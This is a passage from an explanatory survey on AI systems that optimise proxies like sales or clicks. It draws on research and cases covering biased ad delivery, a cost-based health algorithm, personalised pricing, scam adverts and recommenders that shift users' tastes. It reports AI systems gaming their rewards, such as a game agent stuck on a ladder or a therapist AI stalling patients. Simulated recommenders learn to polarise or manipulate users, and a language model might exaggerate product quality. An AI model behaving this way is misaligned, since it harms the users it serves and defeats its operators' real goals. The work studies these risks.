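Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a step's value into the reward leads to the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough. They find that a situation is vulnerable when people can only rarely reach what they really want, and the system can easily repeat a promising step that is worth less than average in itself. Ordinary blade sales don't fit well, because a man can buy blades every month. A dating app fits better, since a user who finds a partner leaves,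 while one who hasn't can go on having promising first conversations for years. Marklund and colleagues give the similar example of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. If it earns rewards when patients resist a compulsion for a minute, and a cured patient brings no more rewards, it may never move on to longer exercises.

A company could make this mistake without deciding to reward steps. Developers often have an AI learn its objective from people's choices between examples. A manager who prefers one sales conversation to another is partly judging where it seems to be heading, but standard methods treat the choice as a judgment of what has already happened. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and comparisons of single steps, these methods learn to reward the expected future instead of the present. Something like this happened in a video game, where an AI with a learned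 objective climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. A razor company would also soon notice if its assistant never sold a razor. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning provider would correct this, but warn that the system might then settle on another intermediate step. The new step could be harder to spot if it still allowed a few sales.

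### Unethical strategies among the winners

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) explains why an AI searching for profit tends to find harmful strategies, even if they are rare. The AI looks through many strategies for the one with the highest apparent risk-adjusted profit. Some are unethical in the economic sense that customers, regulators or others might impose a cost, such as a fine or a boycott, if they found out. The AI's estimates leave this cost out. The *unethical optimization principle* is that, under mild conditions, such an AI is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for the risk.

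If ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable on average once every cost is counted, an estimate that leaves out the penalties will make the unethical ones look better. Suppose 5% of possible razor campaigns are unethical, and their apparent profits follow the same bell curve as those of ethical campaigns but average half a standard deviation more. Among campaigns that look at least two standard deviations better than the ethical average, 13% are unethical. At three standard deviations the figure is 19%, and at four it is 28%. With bell-curve profits, the chance that the most profitable-looking strategy is unethical approaches 100% as the number of strategies grows, but slowly, because the odds rise only roughly with the logarithm of that number.

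Heavy-tailed profits limit the effect. For one standard family of heavy-tailed distributions, only a wider spread of the unethical strategies' profits, not a higher average, raises the odds of an unethical winner in a very large search. A spread that is wider by a fraction γ multiplies those odds by (1 + γ)^ν, where ν is larger when the tails are lighter. If ν is 7, then 5% more spread multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and 50% more spread by about 17.

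Heavy tails help here, though they were so damaging for Kwa and colleagues, because the two papers address different questions. Kwa and colleagues ask how good the winner is, and heavy-tailed errors mean that the winner's score is mostly error. Beale and colleagues ask which group the winner comes from. On a bell curve, the top contenders are close together, so a small advantage often decides who wins. With heavy tails, the winner may be so far ahead that a small advantage hardly matters.

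The principle has less force if unethical strategies tend to be bad business anyway. A campaign that insults its customers, for example, is unlikely to look profitable. The calculations also treat strategies as independent, although a real AI would often be comparing slight variations on the same advert. And because the definition of "unethical" depends on possible penalties, a campaign counts as ethical if the people it harms never find out and no regulator protects them. But the arithmetic requires only that a strategy look more profitable, for whatever reason, so if quietly keeping men single really does raise profits, such campaigns will also be over-represented among the strategies chosen.

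Beale and colleagues suggest using the same effect to decide which strategies to check first. A compliance officer who can't read every strategy should start with those that look most profitable, because they will include the unethical ones the AI is most likely to adopt.

### When is a proxy safe to use?

Most companies use sales targets without seriously harming their customers, partly because a small push on a proxy is often beneficial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the robot wastes nothing, every increase in the objective close to the starting point is a real improvement. In the ten-unit example, a company at r = 1 gains from some attention to revenue, but a company already at r = 9 loses from the first step.

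*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about extremely capable systems. It gives conditions under which such a system does catastrophic harm when it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless, and a system with the right intermediate level of capability is useful. In the paper's example, a coding agent at an electricity company that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. A razor seller's advertising software is much closer in capability to that random agent than to a superintelligence, but deliberately choosing milder optimisation can still be worthwhile.

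A short list of possible actions also helps. If 5% of campaigns are unethical and an AI chooses among five, there is a 77% chance that none of the five is unethical, and a person can easily read them all. An AI that writes 10,000 campaigns will have about 500 unethical ones to choose from. A short list also limits how much the AI can reduce things its objective omits, such as customer welfare. An AI that can only choose between approved pictures of razors has little influence over that welfare.

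The last safeguard is a tight causal link between the proxy and the goal, so that the available ways of raising the proxy mostly work by serving the goal. Repeat sales are a fairly good objective when the customers are men who can easily switch brands, because the company has to keep them content to get the sales. Repeat sales are a much worse objective if they come from a subscription that takes four phone calls to cancel, although the accounts record both the same way.

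Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is too much, because developers can't write down the true goal and so can't measure how the gap between it and the proxy behaves at the extremes. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and call the harmful regime a plausible default. Their claim that the limit can't be known in advance is stronger than their claim that harm is a plausible default, since not knowing the shape of a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. A razor company has an easier task than the developer of a general-purpose system. It can ask a few hundred customers every month whether they are content, and stop optimising when the answers get worse while sales are still rising. This would catch a bad razor or an annoying advert fairly quickly, but probably not a dating app that introduces men to slightly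 less suitable people, because the men would have no way of knowing whom they might have met.

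## Do commercial systems already treat groups differently without being told to?

The closest real match to the razor case is an advert for science careers that reached more men than women, although the advertisers wanted to reach both. Like the men on the dating app, women who never saw the advert could not know what they had missed.

### The price of women's attention

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They ran one plain advert on Facebook in 191 countries, open to every adult user. They offered at most 20 cents a click, and later up to 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the advert was reaching few people. Facebook's software selected who saw the advert and showed it about 4.5 million times, 28% more often to men than to women. The difference was largest among people aged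 25 to 34, where men got a third more showings.

Lambrecht and Tucker call this a field test rather than a *field experiment* because nobody assigned users to treatments at random. Facebook's figures establish the gap, but the researchers had to infer its cause by ruling out other explanations. Women did not seem less interested, since they clicked on 0.167% of showings, against 0.131% for men. They also made up 54% of American Facebook users, so they were not scarce there. The gap had no clear relation to how many women in a country worked or went to school, although the World Bank lacked these figures for more than half of the countries.

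The remaining explanation was price. Facebook sells each chance to show an advert in an instant auction, which takes into account what the advertiser will pay for a click and how likely the user is to click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand showings of the careers advert bring 1.5 clicks from men or 1.8 from women. At 20 cents a click, a thousand showings are worth 30 cents for men and 36 cents for women. If a shampoo company offers 25 cents per thousand showings for men and 50 cents for women, the careers advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though women are more likely to click on it.

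Facebook's suggested bids fit this account. They were higher for reaching women than men, and the difference was especially large in the age group with the widest gap in views. This may be because women were more likely to buy something after clicking on an advert, as they were in one online retailer's records. Men also saw more of a similar advert on three other platforms. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same problem would affect adverts for housing, insurance or shoes.

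The evidence for the price explanation is still indirect, because suggested bids are only a rough guide to the competition. The click rates may also overstate how likely women in general are to click, because Facebook chose which women saw the advert and may have picked those unusually likely to click. In a separate survey of 152 Americans, men and women said they were about equally likely to click, which partly eases this concern.

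Single men get the razor seller's offers because they are worth more to that seller, whereas women missed the careers advert because other companies valued them more. The managers of those companies may never have heard of the advert. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*.

Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy of running one campaign for men and another for women. Facebook automatically blocked this, because US law forbids aiming a job advert at one sex. The researchers also doubt that publishing the algorithm's code would have helped, since a regulator would probably have found only a formula for keeping advertisers' costs down.

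### Invisible pictures and job adverts

An *audit study* tests a deployed system from outside by feeding it controlled inputs. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts for one such study, *Discrimination through optimization*. They first tested the effect of price by running the same advert on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones. This is stronger evidence for the price explanation than the suggested bids are, because only the budget changed.

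Next they kept the budget fixed and ran different adverts at the same time, targeted at the same audience and with the same bidding, so each faced the same competition from other advertisers. Any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's system handled the content. An advert for bodybuilding was shown to an audience more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics to an audience more than 90% female. The picture had the largest effect on the skew, which was there from the start, before the system had enough clicks to learn from.

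The researchers suspected that software was classifying the pictures, so they made some of them 98% transparent. The files still contained the images, but people saw only a white square and couldn't tell the adverts apart. When the adverts were open to all American adults, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for those with feminine subjects.

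Lambrecht and Tucker have good evidence that women were not less likely to click on the careers advert, but Facebook's software may have wrongly predicted from the picture that they would be. That mistake and the higher price of showing adverts to women could both have contributed to fewer women seeing it.

Ali and colleagues then advertised real job listings. Facebook does not report users' race, so they used North Carolina voter records to build an audience in which the white voters lived in one set of regions and the Black voters in another. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region where Facebook showed the advert, except in the roughly one in ten showings that fell outside both sets. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Audiences for housing adverts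 ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black, with little difference by sex. These figures come from the researchers' own adverts, which they had set up to win clicks, so we can't infer from them how large the skew is for a typical employer.

A skewed audience can be harmless. The same researchers advertised lists of the year's best albums, and the country music list went to an audience that was 80% white, while the hip-hop list went to one that was 13% white. This is *harmless targeting*, since nobody loses much by missing a list of albums. When the same software skews the audience for job and housing adverts, the result is *unequal access*, because people who don't see the advert lose an opportunity. *Exploitation* means that a system makes money from someone's weakness, such as an emergency or a tendency to trust strangers, at that person's expense. The careers, job and housing tests show unequal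 access to adverts but not exploitation, and they didn't measure who applied for the jobs or got them.

### The settlement with Meta

On 21 June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits, and announced a settlement the same day. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists the terms. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its audience tools for housing adverts, and built a Variance Reduction System to make delivery more even. In January 2023 the Justice Department said a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026.

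The system compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. If women should receive 50% of an advert's showings and are receiving 60%, the *variance* is 10 percentage points, and the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce it. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10 points for 91.7% of adverts. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes, the requirement was 81% of adverts.

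Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of adverts with and without this system. They switched it on by labelling adverts for other things, such as golf or a hair product, as housing adverts. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10 points in all of them and below 5 in 15. But the auditors could not see Meta's targets and had to estimate them from the adverts that ran with the system on. The results are therefore better evidence that the system makes very different adverts reach similar audiences than that those audiences are the right ones.

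The system made delivery more even, but adverts reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seems to have much less effect. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair advert's audience without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advert, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing advert.

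The settlement's measure is a proxy that has now become a target. It counts showings instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Women who saw the careers advert did tend to see it more often than men did, so counting showings understated the gap. The measure also gives every advert equal weight. Judging by a sample of political adverts, 79% of all showings could escape correction if Meta exempted the largest 19% of adverts, as the target for race allows. Imana and colleagues give no evidence that Meta exploits either loophole. They also tried splitting an advert's budget, which cost less and reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

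The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook and specified only that viewers be adults who lived in, or had recently been in, a given country. NL Times reports that Facebook showed the adverts for receptionists mainly to women and those for mechanics mainly to men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, ruled that this was indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group. Dotto reports for CNN that the institute found Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

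The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to report what it would do. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was considering its options, according to LexisNexis's copy of the story.

The Dutch institute attributed the skew to software that learns from users' clicks. Ali and colleagues' tests with pictures that users couldn't see suggest that this explains only part of it. The cause may not matter much legally, since the lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira note that the institute accepted Global Witness's tests as sufficient for a presumption of discrimination.

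### When cost stands in for need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients who will need extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software reaches 70 million patients a year. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software marked out for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

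The software predicted how much each patient would cost, not how ill they would be. Cost is related to need, because sick people usually require more treatment, but American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* attributes this partly to barriers linked to income and race, and partly to discrimination, which affects both what doctors suggest and how much patients trust them.

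Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the health system spends $10,000 a year on the white patient and $8,000 on the Black patient. A programme that accepts anyone with predicted costs above $9,000 takes only the white patient. If spending rises in proportion to illness, a Black patient must be 12.5% sicker than this pair to qualify, while a white patient could be almost 10% healthier and still get in. (These numbers are invented too.)

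A more accurate forecast would not fix this, because both forecasts in the example are already exactly right. Luck can make any razor advert look better than it is, but this proxy understates the same group's need every time, and checking how well the software predicts costs will not reveal the problem. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed what the software predicted so that it no longer relied on future cost alone, according to Public Health Post.

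The result is again unequal access, this time to care. This case is also clearer than the adverts, because the researchers could compare each score with signs of the patient's actual health. A razor company could make the same mistake if it used past purchases to measure how much men want its blades, because men who live far from any shop that sells the blades would look uninterested.

### Individual prices

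The razor seller's discount for single men means everyone else pays more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses the term "personalized pricing" for prices based on what a person's data suggest they will pay. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that do this without clearly saying so may be breaking the law. CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law* gives three of the FTC's examples: a grocer charges more for milk because the household has several children, a hotel raises its rate for a guest going to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to hospital because its data suggest an emergency.

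All three would be exploitation, since the customer pays more because of a need that leaves little choice. But they illustrate what could violate the law and are not findings about what companies do, for which public evidence is more limited. Consumer Reports found in May 2025 that the grocery chain Kroger had built shopper profiles that included income, family size and education. Such profiles let a company set individual prices, but the finding doesn't prove that Kroger used them that way. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research that did find price discrimination on retail websites.

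A company can also charge some groups more than others without using personal data. If the razor seller raised prices in neighbourhoods with few competing shops, the people living there would pay more, even if the company had no information about who they were. The FTC's proposal would not fit this case well, because it is aimed at prices tailored to individuals.

The proposal relies on disclosure even for individual prices. Mondaq's *(I Always Feel Like) Somebody's Watching Me* explains that the FTC admits it cannot ban the practice outright, and that a company should tell customers what data went into the price. Maryland went further in April 2026 with the first state prohibitions. According to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), the FTC would regard it as deceptive if a retailer let a customer believe that a price rewards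 past purchases when it really reflects income or web searches. A razor company that called its bachelor discount a loyalty reward would run a similar risk. But the proposal doesn't cover targeted advertising, so it would not stop the company from showing its adverts mainly to single men.

The FTC is still gathering facts. On 28 October 2026 it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they set individual prices and pay (FTC, 2026).

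### Scam adverts for people who click on scams

The best evidence of exploitation comes from leaked Meta documents, which Horwitz (2025) reported on for Reuters. In them, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day.

Jacobs reports in *Meta is still profiting from scam ads despite promises to crack down* that people who engage with scam adverts are likely to see more of them. A click on one fake investment scheme raises the estimated chance that the same person will click on another, so the next one is more likely to win the advert auction. This happens without the software measuring gullibility. Someone who clicks on an advert for running shoes sees more shoe adverts for the same reason, which is usually convenient, but with scams it means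 that the people who have shown they may fall for them see the most.

Meta's partial remedy for scam adverts also works through the auction. Meta blocks an advertiser only when its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charges other suspected fraudsters more for their adverts, a practice it calls "penalty bidding". This should make scams less common, but those that survive may be the ones that take the most from each victim, because they can best afford the surcharge. Meta also earns more from each scam advert that runs.

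Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company fights fraud aggressively because "people on our platforms don't want this content" and neither do legitimate advertisers. Jacobs reports that Meta removed 134 million scam adverts in the first half of 2025. The 10% figure is a projection that includes banned goods, so it does not measure income from fraud alone. Still, the documents show that Meta's staff had compared possible fines of up to $1 billion with the revenue from scam adverts and found the fines much smaller. That looks more like a company weighing what it would cost to stop a harm it knew about than an optimiser nobody was watching.

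The documents describe how personalisation shows more scam adverts to people who click on them, but the reporting includes no figures for how many more those people see or how much more money they lose. US courts have not yet settled who is responsible. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit against Meta over fraudsters' adverts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

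### What outside audits miss

Researchers who buy adverts can find out roughly who saw them, but not which bids they lost or what predictions were behind each decision. They can show that the platform skewed who saw the adverts, but not how much of the skew came from prices and how much from guesses about relevance. They also can't tell what anyone at the company intended.

Official access is not always much better. Under the housing settlement, an outside firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs. It can confirm that Meta's calculations are correct, but it would not have noticed that the system made adverts more expensive.

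Exploitation is even harder to detect from outside, because an auditor would have to know which users were vulnerable and follow what they saw over time. Even a lawsuit may not produce the evidence. The Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over scam adverts that used his likeness, and his lawyers argue that Meta's tools optimised and personalised the adverts. The Straits Times' *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge found that Meta had destroyed data central to that claim or allowed it to be erased. The judge called this gross negligence but found no intent to cause harm.

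## Can a system learn to change its customers as well as find them?

Facebook's software could send the careers advert mostly to men without changing anyone. The razor seller's dating app could change its users, and so affect how many single men appear in next year's sales records. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives later. A program that predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

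A service can change who its users are or what its existing users want. If a news site annoys moderate readers until they leave, its audience becomes more uniform although nobody has changed their mind. Neither kind of change is always bad. A system that warns drivers about collisions also changes its own data, because drivers who heed the warnings don't crash.

### Why the horizon matters

Suppose a man scrolls through 100 posts (the numbers here are invented). He clicks on 30% of the football posts and 20% of the angry political ones. Once he has seen ten political posts, though, he starts to like them and clicks on 50% of them.

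A system that counts only the next click compares a 30% chance of a click on football with 20% on politics, and shows the man football every time, for about 30 clicks in 100 posts. It never shows him ten political posts, so it collects no data on how they would affect him. A system that counts clicks over all 100 posts can begin with the ten political ones, which bring two clicks instead of three. The other 90 then bring 45 clicks, for a total of 47. The system makes up the lost click by the 15th post, so changing the man's taste brings more clicks over any longer horizon.

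The longer horizon rewards the system for changing him, but to learn how, it must still show him the ten posts and connect his later clicks with them. His taste can also change under a short horizon. If he had clicked on 35% of political posts from the start, the next-click system would have shown him nothing else, and his taste would have changed. But this would have been a side effect, since the system would have chosen the same posts for a man whose tastes never changed.

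Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a program does not act on it. They tested this with a small game in which cooperating lowers a program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages zero points a round, compared with minus a half for never cooperating. A program that counts only the current round should still never cooperate, and simple programs of this kind almost never did.

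That changed when the researchers trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups the programs often cooperated, partly because those that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when they were compared. Another learning method, also set to ignore the future, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. A program that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so this method credited the current choice with a point that came from the previous one.

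A company can make the same mistake by trying several short-sighted versions of its software and keeping whichever has sold the most razors by the end of the year. This in effect gives the software a one-year horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news feed in which 20 programs competed in this way. The competition made the programs' predictions accurate sooner, and it changed the audience and its interests faster. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection among programs can speed them up.

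### Experiments on simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave a program a long horizon directly. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. In each of ten rounds, a recommender offered a selection of items and the user picked one. The user's taste then drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

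The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole run. The long-horizon one scored 7.49 and the short-horizon one 5.71. Both moved users' tastes, but the long-horizon one moved them much further and gathered them in one region. Judged by users' original tastes, the items they picked from its feed were worth about nothing (−0.08), compared with 1.99 for the short-horizon feed. Users who saw random selections drifted the other way, so the long-horizon recommender's users would not have ended up in the same place without a recommender.

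Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the recommender would act on its incentive. They took their rule for how tastes change from an economic theory and decided where on the circle users would be most predictable. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find and use an opportunity to change users' tastes, but not how often such opportunities arise with real users.

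*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that can change which political posts its users click on. The recommender sent 30 posts to one of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post. A "strong left" user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post made this user more likely, on average, to click on left-wing posts later, up to a limit of 75%.

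The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out which side the user was on, the second quarter to show mainly posts from the opposite side, and the rest to show posts the user now liked more than before. It did the same with four users it had not been trained on.

Showing opposing posts first brings more clicks overall. Suppose each opposing post raises the user's click rate for left-wing posts by a tenth. At the starting rate of 40%, thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18, because seven are enough to raise the rate to its limit.

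Here too, the researchers built in the effect that the recommender exploited. They based it on real studies in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's opinions, but simplified it greatly. The effect did not apply to the centrist user, who was shown mostly centrist posts. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then stayed with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender kept learning to polarise users when it could have done about as well without doing so. But the crude alternative would also have shown a left-wing user about three right-wing posts by chance, so some of its clicks probably came from the same effect.

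*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play the users instead of a hand-written rule. Fifty simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and they tended to rate those genres higher afterwards, particularly after more than 20 pages. This is weak evidence about real people, because the models may have learned from their training text that people come to like what they see often.

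A system can also profit from people's weaknesses without changing them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user every day. The chance that the user watches to the end is e^(−a−b), where *a* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the squared distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this user. Compared with doing something else, watching is worth 10 − 100*a* to the user, so the tricks add nothing to its value.

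A recommender that knew users' preferences and weaknesses, and picked the video they were most likely to finish, got them to finish 77% of its videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. One that picked the video they would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3 a day. Among the recommenders that picked videos for completion, the one that started out knowing only preferences did the least harm, and the one that started out knowing only weaknesses did the most. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to learn human irrationalities than human values.

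But that difference was temporary, because each recommender learned the rest from what users watched, and the results converged towards the same loss. The loss depends on the numbers chosen for the formula. With 14 instead of 10, even the recommender that used every trick would have left users better off than watching nothing, though worse off than watching the videos they liked best. Because users' traits never change in the model, it describes exploitation, as with the scam adverts, and not the production of new single men.

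### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Carroll's co-authors, made the best-known claim that this already happens. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, reviewed in the New Statesman (2021), he said that designers had expected click-maximising algorithms to show people more of what they liked, but that the algorithms learned to change the user's mind "by making the user more predictable". Users with extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable, so making people more extreme helped the algorithms get more clicks.

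This claim is right only if extreme users are easier to predict, feeds can make people more extreme, and the software learned to do so because it brought in more clicks. The simulations support only the third condition, and only for simulated users designed to meet the first two.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, reviewed the evidence from real services. They describe a loop in which people's clicks affect what a feed shows, what the feed shows affects what people think, and what people think affects what they click on. Researchers have found each link separately. For example, automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to get more of them, and Facebook once changed the emotions in users' posts by altering their feeds. But the effects tend to be small or to depend on the setting, and the studies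 measure such different things that Stray and colleagues could not combine them to show the whole loop.

Some of the evidence they collected doesn't fit well with Russell's picture of the extreme user. One study found that readers of white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. People with strong views evidently don't read only their own side, although their clicks may still be predictable.

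More extreme material does not always bring more engagement. Researchers at Facebook (2021) reported that a recommender can amplify some of its users' preferences, which fits part of Russell's account. But in an experiment on the company's platform, reducing people's exposure to problematic content raised overall engagement by 2%.

People could also become more predictable without becoming extreme. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier research in which recommendations led individuals to explore more widely while demand as a whole concentrated on fewer items. If everyone listens to the same few songs, it is easier to guess what anyone will play next. A company that sees its predictions improve would also have to rule out the possibility that its software has got better and its users have not changed.

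None of this refutes Russell. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, so optimising over long horizons is not confined to simulations. But the evidence still falls well short of showing that such systems have already learned to make people predictable.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

A campaign to reduce late-night viewing provides the clearest evidence from a real service that a recommender can respond to a change in its users' behaviour and keep that change going. Luo, Yao and Zhang studied the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). It ran on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the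 platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. It stopped doing so for each user once it had sent them one clip.

The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. At the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day, 2.18% is a little over two minutes.

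Night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to tell from chance.

These averages include many people who never received a clip, since only 18% of the first group and 2% of the second got one. Luo and colleagues estimate that among people who received a clip because of the campaign, night use nearly doubled that week. Such a large effect from one video of under 30 seconds is surprising, and a good reason to repeat the experiment.

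Their explanation is that the recommender's estimates of how much some people liked celebrity videos were too low. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct those estimates. The campaign put more of these videos in their feeds, people watched, and the next round of retraining changed what they were shown. In the eight weeks afterwards, the share of the feed taken up by games videos was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, and the share for anime was 2.5% larger. The shares for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% smaller. The categories that celebrity fans already tended to see generally gained the most. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, did not detectably change.

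The researchers inferred this mechanism from what the feeds showed, and some details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. The recommender seemed to adjust most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the explanation predicts, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

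If their explanation is right, the experiment shows a feedback loop in which people's behaviour changed the recommender and the changed recommender then kept them watching. It doesn't show a plan to change anyone, because the platform's staff chose the clips and raised their ranking, and the recommender only learned from what followed. A system optimised only for the next video would have learned the same thing, since showing people what they have just enjoyed is rewarded immediately. Luo and colleagues also think the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, which in the razor example is closer to finding single men whom the records had missed than to making more men single.

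The campaign still had the opposite of the effect the platform's staff intended. The recommender's objective was engagement, and nothing in that objective marked the extra viewing at 3 a.m. as a problem. The researchers did not measure whether viewers were worse off.

### What would count as proof

By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. Nobody can observe what it would have learned then, but a company could approximate the comparison by testing a long-horizon recommender against one that counts only immediate engagement.

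The experiment would assign users at random to one of the two recommenders, or to a feed of randomly chosen items, and keep them there for many months. Each recommender would have to learn from its own group's data alone. Luo and colleagues point out that on their platform the same software learned from both groups' data, so the campaign may have partly affected the comparison group too, making the measured difference too small.

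The company would also have to measure preferences before and after without relying on clicks in the feed, since the feed determines what people can click on. Stray and colleagues suggest surveys. The company could also occasionally show every group the same items and record what people choose. To test Russell's claim, it could keep a copy of its prediction software from the first day and check whether the copy predicts later choices more accurately than early ones. Because the copy never improves, any gain in accuracy would have to come from changes in the users or from events that affect every group. The researchers would also need to follow people who quit, because otherwise a feed that drove away moderate users would seem to have made them more extreme.

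If both recommenders changed people's tastes by the same amount, a feedback loop would be enough to explain the change. There would be evidence of more than a feedback loop if the long-horizon recommender got fewer clicks early on, changed tastes more than the short-horizon one, and then earned more from the new tastes. The researchers would still have to rule out that it got fewer clicks at first only because it was learning what people already liked.

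The razor company's measurement would be easier, since it could ask the men on its dating app whether they had found a partner. It could compare men matched by software rewarded for three years of razor sales, men matched by software rewarded for this week's sales, and men matched without any sales data. It would need the men's consent, though, and those who agreed might not be typical of men looking for a partner.

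## What do language models do when they are rewarded for sales, profit or approval?

The recommenders in those simulations could only choose among existing items. A language model writes its own text, so it can say anything, true or false. If the razor company uses one to write its adverts and answer its customers, the model can raise sales by describing the razors well or by exaggerating their quality.

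A company can give a model an objective in its instructions, such as increasing sales, or train it to produce the kind of text that has brought in the most sales or the best ratings. Researchers have tried both.

### Winning simulated customers

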